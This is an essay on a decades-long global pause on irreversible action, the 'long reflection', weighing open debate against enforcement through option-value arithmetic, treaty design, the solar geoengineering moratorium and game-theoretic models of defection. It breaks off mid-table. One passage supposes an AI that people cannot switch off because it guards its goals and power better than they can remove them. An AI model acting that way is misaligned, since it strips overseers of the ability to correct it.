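# Open debate and enforcement during a long global pause on irreversible action

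## What a long pause is and why it needs open debate

A long pause is a global moratorium on irreversible action that lasts for decades, centuries or millennia while people go on debating what they should eventually do. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if people could undo it only through sacrifices none of them would accept. Sending self-replicating probes to other galaxies would be one example. Handing power to a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, would probably be another. Most of ordinary life carries on during a long pause.

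The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted. They propose that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a very long time working out what is of value, and only then commit itself to a particular future. The plan has two requirements that are hard to meet together: people must be free to argue, because otherwise they would learn nothing from the delay, and somebody must be able to stop any party that acts before the argument is over, because that party would otherwise settle the question for everyone.

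### The long reflection

*Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with MacAskill, is an early statement of the idea. MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Immanuel Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy, but he also ranked the races by moral worth and thought that women had no place in civil society. Aristotle took ethics as seriously as anyone of his time but defended slavery. Both men were intelligent and well-meaning. MacAskill infers that people today are very likely making equally serious mistakes without noticing, and that a civilisation that spread to the stars now would carry those mistakes with it.

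His remedy is a long pause for thought, starting once humanity has cut the risk of extinction "to basically zero" and has far more knowledge and technology than it has today. Humanity would then hold off from settling space, or from building civilisation in any one particular way, and treat the question of what is valuable as a research project, with perhaps 10 billion people debating it for 10,000 years. He also suggested that people with rival values, who cannot agree on the best future, might all agree to find out what it is before committing to one.

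Ord's version appeared in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gathered its main passages together with earlier ones. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects continued for centuries across many fields while daily life went on. Before each bold step, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at, but not a finished moral theory. He suggests keeping options open as a guiding principle, but some options, such as deliberate human extinction, destroy all the others. He would delay the power to choose those options or require a large supermajority, as constitutions do.

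In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia. It would be a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life.

### How long, and starting from where

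EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference work, lists widely varying lengths for the pause: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and perhaps a million years from a second MacAskill interview. Nobody knows how long moral inquiry takes, so these figures mostly reflect how long humanity could wait without losing much of its future. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. In the second interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill reaches the million-year figure in the same way, comparing it with the half a billion to a billion years that the Earth has left and the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out.

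Will Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, reports that people working on the topic had come to take seriously a reflection lasting only weeks, because very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking. These discussions were not public, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning. With a reflection this short, an enforcer, meaning whatever body or system detects and stops violations, would have to work for a month instead of 10,000 years, but people would have little chance to follow the debate, let alone contradict it.

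All the longer versions start from what Ord calls existential security. *What is existential security*, a forum essay built on quotations from *The Precipice*, quotes his description of it as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. It has to stay low because small yearly risks add up. With a risk of one in 10,000 each year, humanity's chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection would be only about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk over that period near one per cent, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a million.

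Critics doubt that humanity could reach this condition with its options intact. They argue that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, which people were supposed to save for the reflection. The EA Forum Wiki traces this objection to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) quotes Hanson's broader complaint that centuries without practically irreversible change would be unlike anything in the familiar world.

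Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that existential security can come only near the end of the reflection, because people today might steer it into a dead end or call it off early out of collective overconfidence. Ord replied in the comments that he would still deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before settling down to think. He conceded that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification, and said he expects the traps to move slowly enough for people to spot them on the way. If Dai is even partly right, the institutions that enforce a long pause would form before the debate that ought to judge them.

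MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that he thought such an orderly sequence was very unlikely, because billions of people in many nations seldom coordinate so carefully. He gave the eradication of smallpox as an example of a time when they had.

### How it differs from a halt to advanced AI

Proposals to halt the development of advanced AI have a different purpose from a long pause. A halt covers only one technology and aims to avert a danger, and it can end once developers know how to build the systems safely. Dai complains that such proposals leave open how long the halt should last and what it is for. One commenter replies that the vagueness is deliberate because there are many competing theories of what a lasting solution looks like, and all of them need time.

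A halt and a long pause also have different tests for success. A halt succeeds if nobody builds the dangerous system, even if no one has a new idea in the meantime, but a long pause in which no one learned anything would fail even if everybody obeyed it.

Whether a long pause includes a halt to superintelligence development depends on whose version one takes. In the same comment thread, Ord said he had always pictured the long reflection as coming before superintelligence, with narrower and safer tools like Wikipedia or theorem provers to help the thinking. He believed MacAskill had pictured it that way too. But in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill described a world that had already solved the problem of controlling AI, in which artificial agents did moral philosophy and offered arguments while people kept the final judgement. Ord's long pause includes a ban on superintelligence,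 whereas in the version from MacAskill's interview the most powerful technology in history already exists when the pause begins, and the parties have to trust one another with it.

### Why the debate has to be open

A society could wait 10,000 years and only become more confident in the mistaken beliefs it started with. MacAskill's argument from Kant and Aristotle therefore supports a pause only if something during the pause exposes errors that confident and intelligent people cannot see for themselves. In the past, such errors have mostly been exposed by other people. Ord, in his reply to Dai, credits the moral progress of the last three thousand years to a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, often in conditions where very few people were free to take part. He is wary of giving the long reflection a formal structure, because a designed procedure might get stuck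 where an undesigned one would not.

A second reason for open debate is that agreement is evidence of moral truth only if people were free to disagree. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He told the Future of Life Institute that their failure to converge would make him suspect that there was no moral fact to find. But if dissenters risked their jobs or their liberty, neither observers nor the participants could tell whether unanimity after a thousand years came from discovering the truth or from the threats.

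Openness does not guarantee a good debate. In an interview that a commenter quotes in MichaelA's collection, Ord calls present political discourse very poor. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and says that a truce based on today's balance of power between factions would fall short. Dai, who is more pessimistic, counts among humanity's flaws that people are easy to manipulate, that much of moral life is a contest for status, and that people do not realise how bad they are at philosophy. More debate would not obviously fix these flaws, but a closed debate would have them too, with fewer people able to point them out.

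### The conflict with enforcement

Not everyone will stay patient through a debate among billions of people with different values. Some groups care only about their own preferences, and some are so sure of their values that they see almost no chance of changing their minds. Others might join in good faith but become discouraged when the argument turns against them. Any of them might defect by doing what the pause forbids, either secretly or after openly leaving the agreement. One defector is enough to take some irreversible actions. For example, once a fleet of fast probes has left for distant galaxies, it may be impossible to catch.

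The central difficulty in organising a long pause is therefore to keep people open-minded and free to argue while somebody watches for defection and has the strength to stop it. The people being policed are the same people who are supposed to debate openly. That debate has to include whether the pause itself is a mistake, and to a nervous enforcer, someone who publicly argues against the pause looks much like someone preparing to break it.

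A long pause can collapse if enforcement is too strict or too loose. Suppose one bloc of states comes to believe that enforcement is sliding into tyranny, which gives it a reason to leave while it still can. A second bloc believes the rules are so loose that some reckless party will soon take an irreversible step for everyone, so it has a reason to disarm that party by force, without waiting for consent. Tightening the controls to calm the second bloc alarms the first, and the first bloc's preparations to leave are what the second feared. The actual level of control matters less here than what each side believes about it, so even a well-balanced arrangement could fail.

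Readers noticed the gap early. In the comments on MichaelA's collection, a reader called Sanjay asked how anyone would stop people from acting on their own. He said a totalitarian world government could do it, but assumed nobody intended one. MichaelA replied that he did not think anyone had a detailed answer. He took some comfort from the fact that the pause would begin only after humanity had reduced existential risk to a very low level, by which time it would probably have found decent ways to restrain lone actors. That is a fair inference, but humanity would still have to find those restraints before the pause, and ones that worked might have curtailed free discussion.

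MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might need includes both collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures. These two needs can conflict, because an enforcer that provided the stability might make itself permanent. That would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer displace certain values or rulers.

### Option value, with a worked example

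The economic idea behind a long pause is option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Two 1974 papers made this idea precise: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry. Both deal with irreversible projects, such as building over a wilderness. A planner who preserves the wilderness can still decide to build next year, after learning more. A planner who looks only at the expected payoff ignores the value of waiting to learn, and so approves such projects too readily.

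A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the learning. Suppose that an irreversible act will turn out well, with a value of +20, with probability 0.6, and badly, with a value of −20, with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4.

Now suppose that humanity waits, and that waiting costs a tenth of whatever value is at stake. If debate in the meantime reveals the truth for certain, people will act only when the act is good and otherwise leave things alone, which is worth nothing either way. Waiting is then worth

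0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.8,

nearly three times as much as acting at once. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the bad case.

Real debates sometimes reach the wrong verdict. Let q be the probability that the debate reaches the right one, whether the act is good or bad. With probability 0.6 the act is good, and the debate approves it with probability q, which contributes 12q. With probability 0.4 the act is bad, and the debate wrongly approves it with probability 1 − q, which contributes −8(1 − q). The sum is 20q − 8, so after a factor of 0.9 for the delay, waiting and following the verdict is worth 0.9(20q − 8).

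| Probability that the debate is right | Value of waiting and following it | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 10.8 | 4 |

Waiting is the better choice only when q, the chance that the debate reaches the right verdict, is above about 0.62. Making the delay less harmful hardly lowers that threshold. Even if delay did no harm, as MacAskill's comparison with billions of years almost implies, q would still have to exceed 0.6, because people start with a 60 per cent chance that the act is good. If the debate is right less often than that, the act is still more likely good than bad after a negative verdict, so a sensible decision-maker would act anyway and the wait would have achieved nothing. A pause that ruins debate therefore removes its own justification, however little harm the delay does.

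Any value for q, the chance that the right verdict comes out and that those in power follow it, also depends on an assumption about who decides at the end. In an essay that MichaelA quotes at length, Lukas Gloor makes a related objection to option-value arguments in general. He argues that if careful and modest people end up in control of the future, most of the terrible outcomes have already been avoided, and the option to stop is least needed there. Most of the expected harm lies in futures where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people have no control. Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because careful people might learn things that change their assessment of the risks. But his argument means that nobody can credit a pause with the full 10.8 merely because it leaves a choice formally open.

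The example represents enforcement as the probability that the pause holds until the debate is over. Under a light regime, the pause holds with probability 0.7 and the debate, being free, is right with probability 0.9. Under a heavy regime, the pause holds with probability 0.99, but fear cuts the debate's accuracy to 0.65. If a defector's act is worth 4 on average, the same as acting now, the light regime is worth 7.5 and the heavy one about 4.5. If defectors are reckless and their act is always a disaster worth −20, the light regime is worth only 0.3, while the heavy one is still worth about 4.3. The heavy regime is better once a defector's act is worth less than about −6.4. People who disagree about how much control a long pause needs may simply disagree about how bad a defector's act would be.

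If the debate's accuracy is below the threshold, no amount of enforcement can make a pause better than acting at once. If control pushes accuracy down to 0.6, a pause that nobody ever breaks is worth 3.6, compared with 4 for acting at once. This comparison assumes that without a pause humanity would make an average choice together. If, realistically, the most reckless party would move first, acting now is worth much less than 4, and even a pause with a worthless debate could be the better choice. The case for that pause would then be that it keeps a danger away, as a halt does, and would no longer include the promise that humanity will come out of it wiser.

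## What the pause would forbid and what it would leave free

How strict an enforcer must be depends first on what the pause forbids. If the rule covers only a few acts that need large machines, officials can watch the machines and leave everyone else alone. If it covers every change that later generations could not undo, officials will have to monitor farming, medicine, city planning and how people bring up their children. Advocates of the long reflection have mostly not specified how much the pause would cover. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, which Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2021), describes a period of thought before "an irreversible decision of immense importance", such as whether to attempt spreading to the stars. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, reads the same proposal as restricting physical progress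 in general. A modest inspectorate might be enough to enforce the Institute's version, but it is hard to say what the broader version would require.

### Three kinds of irreversible action

Physics makes some acts irreversible. Nothing travels faster than light and the universe is expanding, so a probe that leaves fast enough will eventually be beyond the reach of anything sent after it. Even a small probe, if it could copy itself, could use the matter around another star to multiply exponentially and fortify the system long before anyone arrived to stop it. A radio message to extraterrestrials cannot be recalled, because no later signal can overtake it, and it may reveal something humanity later wishes it had kept secret. Astronomers at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico sent such a message in 1974.

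An AI that nobody can correct belongs with the probes and the messages, but for a different reason. People would fail to switch it off because it was better at keeping its goals and its power than they were at taking them away, not because a law of physics prevented them. They would have to judge whether a particular system would be that good before anyone switched it on.

Other acts are reversible in principle, but only through sacrifices that nobody would accept. Examples would be heritable changes to the genes of half the population and a world constitution under which every state had given up its army. The EA Forum Wiki includes the objection that safety itself requires large, irreversible decisions. This objection applies especially to founding the body that enforces the pause, because if it were strong enough to stop any state, later generations could remove it only by accepting terrible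 losses. A rule against acts of this kind would therefore need an exception for creating its own enforcer.

The remaining kind consists of ordinary changes that are each reversible but become irreversible as they add up. Families buy cars, shops move to the edge of town, councils widen roads, and fifty years later the city cannot function without cars and nobody can afford to rebuild it. Medicine could produce a similar result. Research on Alzheimer's disease and research on clearing worn-out cells from the body are each welcome, but together they might one day end ageing, and a society of ageless people would be very unlikely to vote to bring it back.

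| Kind of action | Example | Who could do it | What an enforcer would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically irreversible | Self-replicating probes | At first, a few states or very large companies | Launch sites and factories in space |
| Physically irreversible | Messages to extraterrestrials | Anyone with a powerful transmitter | Large radio dishes and lasers |
| Irreversible because people would lose the contest | An AI that nobody can correct | Anyone with enough computing power and the right methods | Data centres, chips and perhaps research |
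| Reversible only at great cost | Heritable genetic changes on a large scale | Governments, clinics | Clinics, public programmes, treaties |
| Ordinary changes that add up | Cities built around cars, the end of ageing | Everybody, without intending it | Prices, habits, research, family life |

### Hanson on changes that add up

Robin Hanson thinks ordinary change makes the whole proposal unworkable. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he observes that people's small local choices are often correlated from person to person and year to year, and with what people expect and want. He argues that within a few decades these choices commonly add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would take enormous resources, even where reversal is possible in principle.

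The correlation matters because even a slight shared bias adds up across many people. Suppose that a million people each take one step to the left or right, with even odds. Their steps mostly cancel, leaving a net movement of typically about 1,000 steps to one side. Now suppose that a shared fashion raises each person's chance of stepping right from 50 to 51 per cent. The net movement is then about 20,000 steps to the right, although hardly anyone has behaved differently.

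In the second case, an enforcer would find no culprits. To stop the crowd from drifting, officials would have to change the fashions, expectations and desires that move it. Hanson concludes that preventing such change for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than that needed against nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics, which are exceptional and localised dangers. He thinks it could fairly be called world government. His argument also implies a greater threat to free debate than he states. Debate is one of the main things that change what people expect and want, so an enforcer ordered to stop cumulative change would have a reason to count persuasion among its causes.

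Some readers have replied that a static society is less strange than Hanson supposes. They point out that most people are biased towards the status quo, that large political movements exist to slow change, and that Stone Age tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years at a time. This is some evidence that people could bear a static world, but poor evidence that a mild authority could maintain one. Nobody had to prevent change in the Stone Age, whereas a society that already knows how to invent things would have to stop its members from making changes that benefit them.

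A more promising reply is to narrow the rule so that the pause bans only what is irreversible even in principle. People could still make changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as an honest search for the truth kept governing society's long-term direction. An enforcer could then ignore nearly everything people do. Hanson answered that irreversibility depends on how much effort and coordination a reversal would take. Given enough of both, he said, it is not clear that any choice except total extinction is irreversible.

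Taken literally, this rejoinder goes too far, since no amount of money could bring back a radio signal or a probe that has passed the cosmic horizon. But it does expose a gap in the narrow rule. Advocates of the long reflection also fear a tyranny that lasts forever, or a single creed that every child learns and nobody questions. A ban on strictly irreversible acts would permit both, because the subjects could in principle rise up. To cover these cases, somebody has to choose how hard an act must be to undo before it counts as irreversible.

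Deciding which acts are irreversible cannot be neutral, because what counts as undoing an act depends on what people value. If a company fells an ancient forest and replants it, the timber will be back in eighty years. Someone who cared about timber will say the felling was reversible, but someone who cared about the old trees, or about a beetle that lived only in them, will disagree. An official who rules on the matter settles a small part of the question of what to value, which the pause was supposed to leave open.

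The narrow rule can still be defended if its supporters admit that it would let people's values drift. It would stop anyone from claiming the galaxies or handing control to a machine during the pause, but the people who eventually made those decisions would have values shaped by centuries of change, some of it due to argument and some to fashion, wealth and accident. That may be acceptable, since the values of every earlier generation were formed the same way.

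### What growth does to the rule

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper that defends democratically governed markets as the best system for the far future, attach a number to the problem. Free societies tend to grow richer, and growth brings radical change. At 3 per cent a year, an economy would after 200 years have grown by a factor of

1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369.

(Their own figure is roughly 360.) They argue that humanity could spend a 200-year reflection preparing for change on that scale only if it first blocked the change, which would mean blocking even modest growth. They ask whether a long reflection would require bans on settling space and developing AI.

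Slower growth eases the problem but does not remove it. At 1 per cent a year, the economy would still be seven times as large after two centuries. To keep it from more than doubling in that time, the authorities would have to hold growth to about 0.35 per cent a year.

The argument is strongest against pauses of a few centuries. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill once suggested, growth of 3 per cent a year would multiply the economy by about 10¹²⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth near that rate would have to stop early in such a pause even if no rule forbade it. The economy would then be nearly static for most of the pause, so the choice between blocking growth and living with its effects would arise mainly at the beginning.

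Economic growth does not require irreversible acts. An economy can expand through better medicine, music and software without anyone launching a probe. A pause could forbid only a handful of acts and accept radical change in ordinary life. This seems the more realistic course, but it makes enforcement harder every year, because the forbidden acts become cheaper relative to what people own. Suppose that a fleet of probes would cost a tenth of the world's annual output today. Only a coalition of great powers could pay for it. After 200 years of growth at 3 per cent, the same fleet would cost less than 0.03 per cent of annual output, even with no improvement in the technology, and a single large company might afford it. The enforcer would then have to watch thousands of firms instead of a few governments.

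### A list, a standard or a licence

Even parties that agree on what they fear must decide how to word the ban, and the wording affects how much power officials get. One option is a closed list of forbidden acts. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, takes this approach in its annexes, which name the substances that governments must control. A list leaves officials little to interpret, and a citizen can find out without a lawyer whether a plan is legal. But a list omits whatever its drafters failed to imagine. A committee drawing one up in 1900 would not have thought of AI. Defectors can also design around the wording, for instance by building a probe that copies itself only after receiving a signal from home and insisting that it is not self-replicating. Adding to the list later requires agreement from parties who may by then have invested in what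 others want to ban.

The parties might agree on a general standard that forbids a type of result, such as anything that humanity could not reverse at an acceptable cost. Such a rule covers new inventions automatically, but each of its terms is open to dispute, and officials decide the disputes. People who are unsure where the boundary lies will keep well away from it. An official who dislikes a movement could decide that its plans carry an unacceptable risk of irreversible effects, and a court would struggle to prove him wrong. The standard would also miss ordinary changes that add up to an irreversible one, since no single purchase or experiment would violate it.

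A licence system reverses the default by forbidding everything within some field until an authority permits it. Under the "reverse list" in the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, states must prohibit all dumping except for a few named categories of material, and even those need a permit. Licences let officials attach conditions, learn from early cases and deal with inventions that nobody foresaw. They also give officials the most discretion, which an official could abuse by approving a friend's project or deliberately losing a critic's application. A licensing office hears only from those who apply, so a secret project could escape it as easily as it could escape a list of banned actions.

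Treaties can combine these forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a general standard that treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and it also lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The general standard covers new poisons, while inspectors spend most of their time on the listed chemicals. A long pause could probably do something similar, with a short list for probes, messages and uncorrectable AI, licences in a few fields where mistakes would do great harm, and no rule against ordinary cumulative change. The last part would be a concession to Hanson, because no wording gives an enforcer power over that kind of change without giving it power over nearly everything else.

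### Solar geoengineering, a pause that already exists

Governments have already tried to suspend one hazardous technology, solar geoengineering, worldwide until they understand it better. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. If large-scale releases continued for decades and then stopped abruptly, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Deployment would therefore be difficult to reverse without serious harm.

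In October 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, met in Nagoya, Japan, and adopted a decision on geoengineering. *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* (2010), a report in the chemistry magazine C&EN, quotes its central phrase, that "no climate-related geoengineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until there are good enough scientific grounds for them and governments have properly weighed the risks. The decision exempted small scientific studies in a controlled setting if they were needed to gather specific data and their environmental effects had been assessed beforehand. More than 190 countries agreed to it, but the United States, which is not a party to the convention, did not.

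The headline in C&EN announced a ban, which was more than the countries had agreed to. Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*, which argues against a negotiated moratorium, points out that the decision is a non-binding invitation to governments to consider some guidance. Yet people cite it as a moratorium, often one that covers every kind of climate intervention. According to Just Security, people usually describe moratoria afterwards as stricter than their terms. This matters a good deal for a long pause because a researcher who wants to stay out of trouble will respond to the rule as colleagues and funders describe it, and may never read the text.

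The Verge's *Go ahead and alter the atmosphere, no one's going to stop you* (2024) describes the wording of the global decision as vague, and notes that it leaves out small experiments and may apply only to projects that harm biodiversity. A startup had been burning fungicide on a grill and sending up the resulting sulphur dioxide in weather balloons. After Mexico said it would bar such experiments, the company launched its next balloons from California. The launches were probably too small to affect the climate, so there was no damage to reverse, but they showed that a firm could avoid a national ban by moving to another country, and that the global decision did not stop it there.

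Attempts to improve on the 2010 text have made little progress. Switzerland proposed an expert panel at the United Nations Environment Assembly, but the talks ended in stalemate in March 2024. Later that year the convention's parties restated their cautious position. They also repeated their call for more research into the possible effects, according to the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. A summary of the parties' 2026 conference in Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* mentions no change on the subject.

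### Whether an experiment counts as action

More than 600 academics want something stricter. Their campaign's statement, *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, 2026), asks governments to commit to five measures: no public funding to develop solar geoengineering technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment of technology that others have developed, and no support for establishing solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. The African Ministerial Conference on the Environment has also called for a non-use mechanism.

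The sharpest disagreement concerns outdoor experiments. A rule against irreversible acts would allow a small test, because a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide soon wash out of the air. The campaigners object that experiments attract money, institutions and patents, which narrow later choices and make deployment seem legitimate. They describe this process as learning by doing on the way to possible deployment. Hanson's point about cumulative change applies here, since each grant and each test is easy to undo but the sum of them may not be. The campaigners also doubt that the tests would settle much. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had conceded, in the May 2026 working paper to which they were replying, that field experiments are limited in scope and cannot resolve uncertainties about how the global climate would respond. The gravest risks, in their view, are political: who would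 control the planet's temperature, and what recourse people harmed by that control would have.

Just Security takes the opposite view. It argues that deployment would be premature but research is urgent, and that a moratorium could discourage research because the word suggests that the activity is undesirable as well as postponed. Some research might then continue out of public view. Instead of a negotiated moratorium, Just Security recommends that states and scientists spread the norm that deployment is premature and adopt safeguards much like the conditions of a licence. Researchers would register their projects publicly in advance, publish their results and assess the environmental impact of any outdoor test where it might be significant. They could also promise to stay below a stated effect on the planet's energy balance, release no more than a stated quantity of material and do nothing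 irreversible.

Numerical limits are easier to apply than general standards because a cap in kilograms leaves officials little to interpret. But a cap on each experiment would not prevent a thousand experiments, each just below it, from amounting to deployment. To prevent that, an authority would have to limit the total, which would require knowing about every release, including those by people who had not registered. A complete ban on outdoor tests is simpler to police and stops releases before they add up to deployment, but it forbids many tests that would have harmed nobody.

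The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The campaigners want developers to show that the technology is safe and governable, and they cite a recent opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. If outdoor tests are also forbidden, developers may be unable to gather some of the required evidence, and a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The campaigners need not worry about this, since they do not expect experiments to answer their main objection, but it would be a problem for supporters of a long pause, who want people to be able to learn that an act was safe after all.

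### The charge that a ban silences debate

Complaints of censorship date back to the 2010 decision. On the day the parties adopted it, Bart Gordon, the outgoing chairman of the US House science committee, warned in a report against a research moratorium that "stifles science". He said he did not favour deployment, but thought failing to understand the options was itself a danger. UNEP's 2026 paper, as the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign quotes it, contrasted people who call for stronger governance with those who "wish to silence discourse".

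The campaigners reject the description. They say they have enlivened the debate, and that their proposal targets the steps that turn research into a usable technology and leaves atmospheric and climate science alone. They add that the conventions against biological and chemical weapons did not silence discussion or hold back decades of progress in biology and chemistry.

They seem to be right about speech in the ordinary sense. None of the five measures would punish anyone for arguing that the world should cool itself with sulphur, and sixteen years after the Nagoya decision a United Nations body was still recommending more research. Just Security predicts a chilling effect but gives no count of projects that scientists abandoned. However, the comparison with weapons treaties is weaker than it looks, because those treaties allow peaceful work with dangerous agents, whereas the non-use agreement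 would stop outdoor tests whatever their purpose.

The commitment not to support geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies comes closest to limiting debate. Citizens could still argue for the technology at home and might persuade their government. But on a plain reading, that government would already have promised not to support it in the forums where countries would have to decide on it together.

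## Why a party would break the pause and what would deter it

Any party can choose to break the pause, however clear the rule is. A party is any group that could carry out an irreversible act, such as a state, a company or a religious movement. Whether it breaks the pause depends on what it expects to happen if it does, compared with what it expects if it complies.

Let G be what a party gains if it breaks the rule and nobody catches it in time, L what it loses if the enforcer does catch it, and p the probability of being caught. Let V be the value of staying in, which consists mostly of the share the party hopes to get in the final settlement. A party that cares only about its own expected result will defect when

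(1 − p)G − pL > V.

Suppose G is 100, L is 20 and p is 0.5. Defection is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40. A party that expects 50 from the final settlement keeps to the pause, and one that expects 30 breaks it.

The enforcer has to catch the party within its breakout time, the time between its first violation and a result that others can no longer reverse. If inspectors discover a fleet of probes a year after launch, they can punish the sender, but the sender still has its galaxies. Its result is G − L, or 80, far better than anything it could expect from staying. The party's belief about p also matters more than the true figure. If the enforcer would catch 70 per cent of violators but a party thinks the figure is 40 per cent, that party values defection at 52 and leaves, even though it will probably fail.

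Better inspection raises p, but an enforcer can also try to raise L. With p at 0.5, a penalty above 40 would deter even the party that expects only 30 from the settlement. But inspectors make mistakes, so a heavy penalty also puts innocent parties at risk. If a compliant party has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly convicted, a penalty of 400 takes 20 off the value of staying in. A party that had expected 50 from the settlement would then expect only 30, and might reasonably refuse to join. Some parties are also almost impossible to deter. If a sect values an eternal empire at 10,000 and the settlement at 50, the enforcer would need a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it.

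### When the debate gives a party a reason to leave

The value of staying in the pause changes as the debate goes on. Suppose a party joins when it expects staying to be worth 50 and defecting to be worth 40. Over the next few decades its arguments lose ground and its own young people start to doubt them, until it expects only 30 from staying. Defecting is still worth 40, because the enforcer is just as watchful and the penalty is the same, so the party leaves.

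This limits what a debate can conclude while the pause holds. If two parties will divide a future worth 100, and each can defect on the terms above, neither will accept less than 40, so the pause survives only while both expect between 40 and 60. If people began to see that one side was badly mistaken, and its prospects fell to 20, that side would break the pause before they could act on what they had learned. The debate could reach a split of 95 to 5 only if the enforcer caught more than 79 per cent of violations.

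An enforcer that understood this would have a motive to keep the debate inconclusive. It could do this without banning any opinion, for instance by funding the losing side's research or delaying a vote that might show how much support that side had lost. These tactics would prolong the pause, but people would learn less from it.

### Guaranteed shares

The parties could limit what anyone can lose from the debate instead of slowing it. If the party that now expects only 30 from staying in has a guaranteed minimum of 45, staying in is again worth more than the 40 it could get by defecting. The guarantee might be a fixed fraction of the reachable galaxies, or control over its own territory whatever the majority decides.

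The party must also believe that the others will honour the guarantee, perhaps centuries later, when they may have come to find the party's values repugnant. If it expects to get 30 if the others break the guarantee, it must believe there is more than a two-in-three chance that they will honour it.

Guarantees limit the debate by settling part of the outcome in advance. If two parties are each promised 45 of the original 100, only 10 remains open. With three parties, the promises would total 135, more than there is to share. The table shows how much would remain open to debate if each party could gain 100 by defecting and got only the smallest guarantee that would keep it from doing so.

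| Chance of catching a defector | Smallest guarantee per party | Left open with two parties | Left open with five parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | Nothing: the guarantees exceed 100 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 44 | Nothing: the guarantees exceed 100 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 68 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 92 | 80 |

Therefore, the better the parties can already detect violations, the less they have to guarantee one another. If detection is poor, they have to give away most of the future to stop one another from seizing it.

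The American constitution of 1787 contains a guarantee of this sort. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia would not join a union that could stop them importing slaves, so the constitution barred Congress from banning the trade before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment. The guarantee helped to bring those states in, but it also meant that national debate could not lead to a ban for twenty years, although many delegates already thought the trade wrong. MacAskill cites errors like the defence of slavery as the reason for a long reflection, and a guaranteed share could protect such an error.

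Guarantees also go to the parties that could do damage by leaving the pause. A small nation without rockets gets nothing, because nobody needs to persuade it to wait, and a party that wants a larger share has a reason to build up its capacity to defect before negotiations start.

This remedy works better for some values than for others. A party that wants a comfortable future for its own people might be content with one galaxy in a million, and the future may be large enough to satisfy thousands of such parties. But a party that wants to end cruelty everywhere would gain little from a region where it may forbid cruelty, because it cares about what happens in everyone else's regions. A fallback settlement, which would apply if the debate ended without agreement, has much the same limits.

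### Whether expected defection unravels the pause

Stocker thinks a long reflection would collapse because everyone would expect it to. If a group values being the first to explore the galaxy more than the safer future that waiting would bring, it is selfishly rational for that group to break the pause. Once this is widely known, the others expect the pause to fail. Keeping to it is then worth less to them, which makes breaking it more attractive, and so on until the chance of completing the reflection is zero. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this collapse.

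We can test the argument with two parties, using the numbers above and adding the case where one expects the other to defect. If both comply, each gets 50. If only one defects, it gets 40 and the other gets nothing. If both defect, they race, and each gets 20.

| | The rival complies | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The party complies | 50 | 0 |
| The party defects | 40 | 20 |

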